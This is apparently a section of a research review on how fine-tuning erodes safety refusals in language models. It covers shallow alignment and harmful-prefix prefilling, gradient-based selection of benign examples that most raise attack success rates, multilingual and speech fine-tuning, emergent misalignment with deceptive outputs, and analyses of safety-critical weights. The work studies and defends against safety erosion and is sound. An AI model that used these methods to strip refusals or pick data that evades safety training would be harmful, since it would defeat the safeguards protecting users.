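The sum $\sum a_i^2$ is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token and 0.25 if four openings are equally common. If $S$ = 0.95 and unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings, the bracket is −0.945 with one refusal opening and −0.233 with four, so safety declines about four times as fast when all refusals open the same way. When $S$ is low enough, the bracket becomes positive and the model becomes safer. The formula does not include the pretrained distribution.

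Huang and colleagues tested this by aligning two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, on safety datasets of varying diversity. Models with more uniform refusals started out equally safe but lost safety faster when fine-tuned, both on unsafe data and on Alpaca, a benign instruction dataset. The formula fits the unsafe data better, since an aligned model seldom begins its answers to Alpaca prompts with a refusal. The Alpaca result may also have another cause, because all the models had gone through a warm-up on Alpaca before safety training, and Huang and colleagues show that models adapt faster to data they have already been trained on.

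*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual examples. It predicts that the examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions, which have the largest gradients, cause the most reversion. Larger gradients move the weights further under the other accounts too, so confirming this prediction would not favour elasticity over them.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

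How fast damage grows early in training can distinguish direct overlap from curvature. A researcher could fine-tune with plain gradient descent and very small steps, then plot the KL divergence on harmful prompts against training time on log-log axes. A slope of 4 would support the AIC, and a slope of 2 would mean the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the beginning. Refusal rates would not suit this test because they can drop suddenly even when the drift is steady. In the toy model with equal response, successive shifts of 1.5 lower the refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.81, 0.49 and 0.17.

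Elasticity predicts that as refusals decline, the model's answers to harmful prompts will move closer to those of its pretrained version. If compliance comes from the fine-tuning data, the answers should instead resemble that data in style and opening words, and may move away from both the aligned and pretrained models.

Reversing the order of training would be a stronger test. Suppose a model learns to refuse harmful requests during pretraining, and a smaller fine-tuning run then teaches it to comply. If elasticity is right, further training on text that contains neither refusals nor compliance, such as encyclopaedia articles, should restore the refusals. The missing-force argument predicts no particular direction. Huang and colleagues came close to this design when they trained misaligned models on benign answers, and the misalignment quickly fell. But those answers were themselves examples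 of good behaviour, so they could have produced the improvement without any pull from pretraining.

An anchor on harmful prompts would preserve refusals under all of these accounts, so its success would not show which of them is correct.

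## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can measure how much the training examples matter by fine-tuning copies of one model on different data with the same SFT loss function. If refusals then fall by very different amounts, the loss function alone cannot explain how much a model's safety behaviour weakens.

### The first results with harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and for Llama 2 also LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. Each run made one pass over the data. For Llama 2, they updated all weights, using the officially recommended learning rate and batch size.

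The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the ASR in the table is the share of answers graded 5.

| Model | Training data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
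| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rates before training differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. Qi and colleagues kept each prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts cannot explain the increases. Small sets of openly harmful examples raised the rates even more in both models.

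Benign training weakened refusals unevenly, leaving both models consistently more vulnerable to requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than to most others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well. They also found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally worsened the damage from training on Alpaca, while more passes over the data did not always do so.

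Adding refusals to the training data reduced the rise in ASR. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo after training was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, but those two results differ by only about eight prompts. The objective was still maximum likelihood, but it now also rewarded refusing harmful prompts. The ASR still stayed well above its original 5.5%.

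### Ranking benign examples by risk

Comparing subsets of one dataset gives a cleaner test. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Luxi He and colleagues did this in 2024 by selecting benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers more than those of refusals. Training on 100 of these examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

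Wang and colleagues ranked all the examples in each dataset instead of picking out only the extremes. They scored each example by whether a single training step on it would move the weights more towards the "danger" direction described earlier or towards the safety direction. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each of five 1,000-example subsets, using the same LoRA settings and ten passes over the data. The table gives the ASR for one of their two danger directions.

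| Model | Dataset | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
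| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Within each row, the starting model, loss, optimiser and number of examples are the same, yet the ASR for Qwen3-8B on Dolly varies by a factor of 28. The SFT objective alone therefore cannot determine how far refusals fall. A different objective might still have lowered all five figures. Testing that would require an experiment that fixes the data and varies the objective.

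The ordering is less certain than the wide range. Wang and colleagues computed each danger score at a checkpoint where the model's safety was especially sensitive to further drift. They sometimes rejected their first choice of checkpoint because its scores did not predict the damage consistently, and in three of their twelve combinations of model, dataset and danger direction they used their third or fourth choice. This selection makes the ranking look more reliable than it would be on a new dataset. It does not affect the central finding, because every ASR comes from testing a model after training.

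Finding a few dangerous examples is also easier than ranking all of them. When Wang and colleagues applied the earlier gradient method to Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the subset it ranked riskiest produced an attack success rate of 3.5%, while the middle-ranked subset produced 38.7%.

Some of the risk carries over between models. Scores from Llama 3.1 8B separated harmful from harmless subsets for Qwen3-8B, with ASRs ranging from 42.6% to 1.6%. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, where ASRs ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%. The training settings still mattered, as the riskiest subset produced an ASR of only 10.7% when Wang and colleagues updated all of Qwen3-8B's weights at a tenth of the LoRA learning rate.

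### Can data selection prevent the erosion?

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored examples by how far the training answer shifts the model's internal activations towards compliance. They trained three models with LoRA on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring, or 1,000 random ones. These are the ASRs on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model | Dataset | Before | Lowest-scoring | Random | Highest-scoring |
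|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 2.0% | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 0.8% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 3.3% | 21.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 83.5% |

In five of the six cases, training on the lowest-scoring examples lowered the model's ASR below its starting value. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that selecting examples gave much weaker protection. Training on the 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did less damage than training on random examples, but the ASR still exceeded 52% under every alignment condition. That experiment updated all the weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues used LoRA. The scoring methods and starting models also differed, so the contrast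 cannot be attributed to any one of them.

Developers usually want to keep most of their data. In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. With Alpaca, this lowered the ASR of Llama 3.1 from 61.8% to 32.5%. With Dolly, it lowered the ASR of Llama 3 from 79.0% to 60.0%, which is still nearly five times the rate before training. Part of the improvement may come from training on fewer examples, which could be tested by removing a random fifth instead.

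In the same experiment, the results also depended on the starting model. Training on all 10,000 Alpaca examples brought Llama 3 to 23.8%, but Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 both reached 61.8%. All three had started between 9.5% and 12.8%, so a model's refusal rate before training was a poor predictor of how well its refusals would last.

### Open-ended questions and longer answers

Examples in Dolly are labelled by type. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring examples were brainstorming tasks and general or open questions, often with long answers. Classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage were more common among the lowest-scoring examples. One high-risk example asks for views on parenting, while a low-risk one asks what a scientist mainly studied and supplies a biography containing the answer.

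One reason may be that improbable tokens cause the largest updates in SFT. When the prompt contains the answer, the model may already give each next word a probability close to 1. An open question has many reasonable answers, so the words of any one example are less probable and cause larger updates. Longer answers also count for more when the loss is averaged over all answer tokens in a batch.

Larger updates do not necessarily reduce refusals, but open-ended answers also train the model to engage at length with whatever the user asks. Zhang and colleagues propose that these examples make the model more compliant in general.

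So far, the only evidence that length matters is its correlation with the risk score. Length can distort such scores, as Wang and colleagues found with their gradient-based method. Without a correction for the size of each update, the method tended to give short answers higher risk scores, and the ASR gap between the riskiest and safest subsets shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points. Training on the same open-ended answers cut to different lengths would separate the effect of length from that of question type.

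The very low ASRs after training on low-scoring examples also need careful interpretation, because they don't necessarily mean that the model refused. A model trained on terse answers may respond to a harmful request in a few words, which a judge may not rate as harmful. Such an answer is still safer than detailed instructions.

Some of the "benign" examples are also not strictly harmless. In one of the high-risk examples, the user asks how to fake an illness to miss school, and the answer explains how. Training on it directly teaches the model to help with a minor deception. Repeating the experiments without such examples would show how much of the damage comes from strictly harmless data.

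Other features of the text may contribute. *Accidental Misalignment* (Habibe and Jin, 2025) reports that structural and linguistic patterns in seemingly benign datasets correlate with vulnerability to adversarial prompts. To show that a pattern causes this vulnerability, researchers would have to change it while keeping the rest of the data fixed.

### The same examples in other languages

Translation comes close to such an experiment because it changes the tokens but largely preserves the meaning. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study covered 357 models, including repeated runs and variations.

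They tested the models on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. Native speakers checked the translated requests, and a translation model translated the answers into English for the benchmark's judge. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the smallest model in each family fulfilled, for three of the nine training languages.

| Model | Training language | English test, before | English test, after | Training-language test, before | Training-language test, after |
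|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
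| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

After training on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. The larger Gemma-3-4B had the largest relative increase, complying with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese. Training it in English barely changed its compliance in English. Compliance rates in languages other than English started low, which makes such ratios look larger.

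After training, Qwen3-0.6B also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that its general quality had declined. Its falls in harmful compliance are therefore not clear safety gains. Across all six models, Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between compliance and scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. Harmful compliance rose in both Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, although the score rose in the first and fell in the second. A stable capability score is thus not reliable evidence that refusals have survived.

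The main runs used a high LoRA scaling factor, which amplifies the weight changes. At a quarter of that factor, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English rose from 30.2% to between 36.8% and 44.8%, a smaller but still substantial increase. The results for Irish are harder to interpret because reviewers judged 17% of a sample of translated training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for the other languages.

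### The same words as text or speech

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) fine-tuned three speech-input models on harmless spoken questions and tested them with harmful spoken requests. Kimi-Audio's attack success rate was 4.6% before training and 5.4% after training on a random quarter of one dataset. It reached 87.1% after training on the quarter whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests. On a second benchmark, the same model's rate rose much less, from 14.2% to 26.3%.

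Training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the data furthest from harmful requests left the attack success rate at 3.3%. The same approach did not protect Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, the same increase as with random data.

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts of the same selected questions, with the same LoRA settings and number of steps.

| Model | Before | After training on speech | After training on text |
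|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Training on speech did more damage than training on text in one model and less in the other, so the risk does not depend on the words alone. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model converts audio into inputs for its language model. Wang and colleagues found that risk scores transfer well between text models, but the scores may still fail when the inputs reach the model in another form.

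In this study, training on data with written-out reasoning damaged safety less than training on the other datasets, and it lowered the ASR on the second benchmark. The models sometimes began to comply with a harmful request and then corrected themselves while reasoning. This dataset also differed from the others in content, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training on harmful examples can do more than reduce refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave threatening or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. A test for it uses ordinary prompts rather than harmful requests, so it measures a different outcome from ASR.

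Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. The copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person. An automatic judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10, and the gap between the two copies' scores was the measure of emergent misalignment.

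Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap with both seeds. The gap was 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek, and 1.0 and 1.2 for Qwen. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to have larger gaps across the study. Three other models showed a significant gap with only one seed. The same data and loss can therefore cause broad misbehaviour in one model and none in another.

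Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one without a significant gap. In DeepSeek this came after 8 of 40 steps, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task with one seed and all of it with the other. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of task performance, and the average over all seven was 93%. Similarly, in the earlier toy model with one shared logit, refusals keep falling after the training loss has almost stopped improving.

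A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist, and the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the checkpoints and to declare them safe. New prompts would give a stricter test. Early stopping failed when they trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. The benchmark includes questions about harm and safety, so this training task was close to the behaviour under test.

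These results provide little evidence about whether early stopping would preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning. The measure subtracts any damage that insecure and secure code both cause, and that shared damage would include ordinary safety erosion. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Hawkins and colleagues, one pass over harmless data already caused large losses in safety.

Fine-tuning services often do not give customers access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points.

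Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can also show emergent misalignment. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. This data is harmful, unlike the image questions in LLaVA-Instruct. They then asked the model unrelated questions and recorded the worst score among three answers to each, on a misalignment scale from 0 to 100.

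| LoRA rank | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

At rank 8, a text-only test would have missed nearly all of the misalignment. But the two tests contain different questions, so the images may not account for the whole gap. Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. This is identical to the rank-8 result, including the margin of error, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

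Poor-quality output can also look like misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes GPT-4o models that scored high on both misalignment and incoherence after training on human-written answers. Malicious datasets produced only slightly higher misalignment scores than their benign counterparts, and not consistently. Both scores fell when a language model lightly rewrote the answers before training. Without a benign control such as the secure code, researchers could mistake this general loss of coherence for an effect of harmful content.

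## Measurements inside the model during fine-tuning

Experiments with different training data can identify which examples weaken refusals, but not what those examples change inside the model. To study these changes, researchers record token probabilities, gradients or activations (the intermediate values a model computes from a text) and compare them with the refusal rate. This comparison shows only correlation, because a change that accompanies the loss of refusals may be a result of it. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering one part of the model or its output and testing whether refusals change.

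### Shallow safety alignment

Safety alignment is shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues (2024) studied this using 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave an aligned model and its pretrained base the same instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, then computed KL(aligned ‖ base) for the prediction of token $k$. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones.

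A shallow change can make a harmful answer very improbable. Suppose a base model gives the opening of such an answer a probability of 0.5, and the rest, given that opening, a probability of 0.01. If alignment lowers the probability of the opening to 0.0005 and changes nothing else, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely. But if someone supplies the opening, the rest still has a probability of 0.01, the same as before alignment.

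Alignment also teaches a chat format and stock opening phrases, which could raise the KL divergence at the first tokens even without any safety training, so the KL curve alone does not prove that safety training is shallow. Forcing the opening of the answer is a more direct test. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. The aligned Llama 2 gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when forced to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with forty.

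The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. SFT examples seldom contain a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal receives almost no penalty for continuing a harmful answer, because it rarely starts one.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This reduced the ASR from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model's answer was forced to begin with five harmful tokens. After ordinary SFT on dialogue summaries, the ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same SFT. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%. The other half of the training used ordinary refusals, so some of the protection may come from additional safety training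 rather than from learning to refuse after a harmful opening. A control model trained only on ordinary refusals would separate the two effects.

### Which tokens move first

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples to track, token by token, how it stopped refusing. They recorded the loss and gradient size at each position in the training answers. They also sampled answers to separate harmful test prompts and measured KL(fine-tuned ‖ aligned) at each position.

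At the start of training, the opening tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the aligned model's at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

This order follows from the likelihood loss, which produces the largest gradients on improbable tokens. An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability. But given that opening, a shallowly aligned model predicts the rest almost as well as its base model does, so the later tokens produce smaller gradients.

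The paper's appendix reports the same gradient pattern for two harmless datasets, dialogue summaries and database queries. Aligned models often open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but these training examples start directly with the summary or query, so their first tokens are improbable too. Training on the summaries raised the ASR from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps and to 25.5% after more than 600. With the queries, the ASR was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. Most of the increase came in the first ten steps, whereas the curvature theory predicts a slow start.

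However, these gradients mainly lower the probability of "Sure" rather than "I cannot", because the model gives a refusal almost no probability when a user asks for a summary. Qi and colleagues suggest that large updates to the opening tokens also disrupt how the model begins refusals to harmful prompts. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the measurements for benign fine-tuning cover only gradients on the training data.

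The optimiser also complicates the explanation. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so the first update is about the same size whether the gradients are large or small. The opening tokens matter mainly because they most influence the update's direction.

Qi and colleagues repeated ordinary SFT with the ten-step learning-rate warm-up they used for their constrained loss, which tests the effect of the early steps. The table gives the ASR after training.

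| Training data | SFT | SFT with warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |

With the same data and loss, ten warm-up steps with smaller updates removed most of the harm from benign training and left performance on the three harmless tasks almost unchanged. Much of that harm was therefore not necessary for learning the task. The result does not isolate the effect of the opening tokens, because a warm-up shrinks the updates from every token. A warm-up also does not protect the model when the data itself teaches it to comply with harmful requests.

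### Safety routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that a model that loses its refusals during fine-tuning still detects harmful requests but answers them anyway. Pretraining teaches a model to represent harmful content internally, and alignment then connects those representations to refusals. The paper calls this connection routing and places it in the model's last layers.

The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on about 10,000 refusals, and most of the measurements compare this model before and after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. This benign fine-tuning raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 59.6%.

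The researchers first looked for the weights that refusals are most sensitive to. For each block of weights, they computed the Fisher matrix from the gradients of refusals and took its largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness. Benign training reduced sharpness in the middle layers but increased it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's feed-forward output. In a control experiment with a model trained on science questions, the same block's sharpness for correct answers increased by a factor of only 1.2.

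Weaker refusals could cause the increased sharpness, rather than the reverse. The Fisher matrix contains squared gradients, and the gradient for a refusal token grows as its probability falls. If that probability drops from 0.99 to 0.9, the logit gradient grows tenfold and its square a hundredfold. This can explain higher sharpness in general, but not why the increase appears only in the last layers.

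The next measurement used a logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. It compared the highest refusal-token score with the highest compliance-token score at the first position of the answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. This suggests that benign training left a refusal signal in place and strengthened a competing one, though the evidence is only correlational.

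The third experiment used activation patching. The researchers gave both models the same harmful prompt and copied the aligned model's activations after one layer into the fine-tuned model, again only at the first answer position. Copying them after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin between refusal and compliance scores. Copying in the other direction made the aligned model favour compliance.

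The 96.9% figure is little evidence of where the change occurred. After the last layer, a model only normalises the activations and converts them into token scores, so copying activations there replaces nearly everything that determines the next token. Copying earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later computation overrides the restored signal. But the experiment kept the fine-tuned model's activations at all the prompt positions, and the later layers also use those activations. Some of the change could therefore be in how the model processes the prompt.

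The researchers also tested whether refusals could be restored in the model's answers. Forcing the fine-tuned model to begin with "I'm sorry" cut its ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%. For a version that had started with only 256 safety examples, the ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The paper presents this as evidence that safety-related representations survive benign training. But Qi and colleagues had found similar falls in base models with no safety training, so the ability to continue a refusal could come entirely from pretraining.

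Retraining was even more effective. After training on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. This quick recovery is consistent with the model still recognising harmful requests, but it could also mean that refusing is easy to learn from scratch. Researchers could check this by training a model that had never learned to refuse on the same ten examples.

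The damage was also less specific to safety than expected under the routing account. Training the standard Llama 3.1 Instruct model on 100 Alpaca examples raised its ASR from 6.2% to 75.4% and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over chance.

### Parameter drift towards danger directions

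The weights themselves offer a way to follow the whole training run. In the experiments with Dolly and Alpaca described earlier, Wang and colleagues built each danger direction by fine-tuning a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracting its original weights. They scaled this difference to length 1, giving $\hat V$. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps of benign training, the drift towards danger is

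$$\langle \theta_t-\theta_0,\ \hat V\rangle.$$

One measure grows when benign training moves the weights in the same direction as the unsafe training did. A second is drift along the safety direction.

Drift towards danger grew throughout training in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, while drift along the safety direction stayed near zero or became slightly negative. Larger datasets produced more drift and more damage. For Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 raised the final drift along one danger direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered the safety score from 3.8 to −0.3. More examples also meant more training steps, so many other quantities would have grown too.

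Wang and colleagues tested the directions by adding multiples of them to the original weights, without any benign training. Moving along either danger direction made all three models less safe. Moving along the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 safer, but it had no consistent effect on Llama 2 beyond a short distance. These results show that the danger directions can cause harm, but showing that they account for the harm in benign training would require removing the component along them from a benign update and testing whether refusals return.

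The earlier risk scores for individual examples use the same idea. Let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one training step on example $z$ would make to weight matrix $m$. The risk score is

$$s(z)=\sum_m\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

Dividing by the length of each change means that only its direction counts.

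A first-order approximation relates this to likelihood. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. If $D$ is the full difference between the unsafe model and the original, then

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot D \approx \eta\,\big[L(z,\text{original})-L(z,\text{unsafe})\big].$$

Apart from the scaling, an example therefore looks dangerous if the unsafe model assigns its answer a higher probability than the original model does. A harmless text can score high because the unsafe model has learned to answer every request directly, so it may also assign a higher probability to a direct, harmless answer.

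In the earlier training runs on subsets of Dolly, ranking by the full score produced a 68.7-point gap in Qwen3-8B's attack success rate between the riskiest and safest subsets. Ranking by the danger direction alone produced a 64.5-point gap, and ranking by the safety direction alone produced a 20.9-point gap. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the danger direction, although the ranking was less consistent without the safety direction.

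### Safety-critical weights

If refusals depended on only a few weights, small updates could easily disrupt them. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in Llama 2 chat models. One of their measures multiplies each weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. They computed it once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

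The resulting set contained about 3% of the weights. Setting these to zero raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, so some of those answers may not have been useful to an attacker. Still, the result shows that refusals in these models depended on a small part of the network.

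Deleting a small set of safety-critical weights can be enough to break refusals, but fine-tuning can also remove refusals without changing those weights. When Wei and colleagues froze them during fine-tuning, the protection held only against minor changes to the model. They suggest that the other weights can form new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

Training can also make refusals depend less on a small number of components. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes a model's safety neurons and then gradually removes them during further training, starting with the most important, so the rest of the model has to take over their role. The trained model resists attacks that delete safety neurons, but it may not resist fine-tuning, which can change refusals without deleting anything.

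### The safe basin

Another way to study fragility is to change all the weights at once. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to four aligned models, scaling the changes to the size of each layer's weights. Refusals survived small changes but disappeared abruptly beyond a certain distance from the original weights, while scores on general tests declined more gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals survive the safety basin.

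The VISAGE score is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR) over random weight changes of up to half the size of each layer. Llama 2 scored 85.3. If its ASR were 0% inside the basin and 100% outside, the basin's edge would lie at changes of about 43% of each layer's size.

The edge may be abrupt partly because the models always chose the most probable token, so a smooth change inside the model can produce a sudden change in the ASR. For example, a fall in the probability of a refusal opening from 0.95 to 0.51 would leave the answer unchanged, but a further fall to 0.49 could turn it into compliance.

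The score also depends on the prompt. Removing the system prompt lowered an early Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8 without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning can destroy refusals with far smaller weight changes than those at the edge of this basin. In the experiment with 100 harmful examples, six AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 could move each weight by only about 0.00012, or around 1% of a typical weight in a model of this size. Yet the ASR reached 87.9%. The basin must be very narrow in the direction of harmful training, though it is wide in random directions.

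*AsFT* (2025) supports this with an intervention on Llama 2. The model kept refusing when its weights were moved over a wide range along the line between the unaligned and aligned models, but much smaller changes in a harmful direction stopped the refusals. Wang and colleagues observed that safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed as drift accumulated, which also fits a basin with an edge.

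Peng and colleagues propose the VISAGE score to predict the risk of fine-tuning before training begins. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna. After training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. With 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Two models with such similar results cannot establish that the score predicts risk, and none of these runs used only benign data.

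Later papers use VISAGE to evaluate models after fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* defines alignment drift as the drop in the VISAGE score. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for a repaired Qwen 2.5 7B, higher than for the alternatives it tested. Both scores are averages over random directions, so a high score does not rule out that a small weight change in the direction of the next training run would make the model unsafe.

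### Shared directions for safety and learning

Directions in a model's weights that affect safety may also affect everything else the model learns. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

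Keeping the alignment directions made both kinds of update more effective than keeping random directions did, with larger improvements in mathematics and larger increases in harm. The difference was sometimes small. For Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the top three-quarters of the alignment directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness but also lowered mathematical accuracy.

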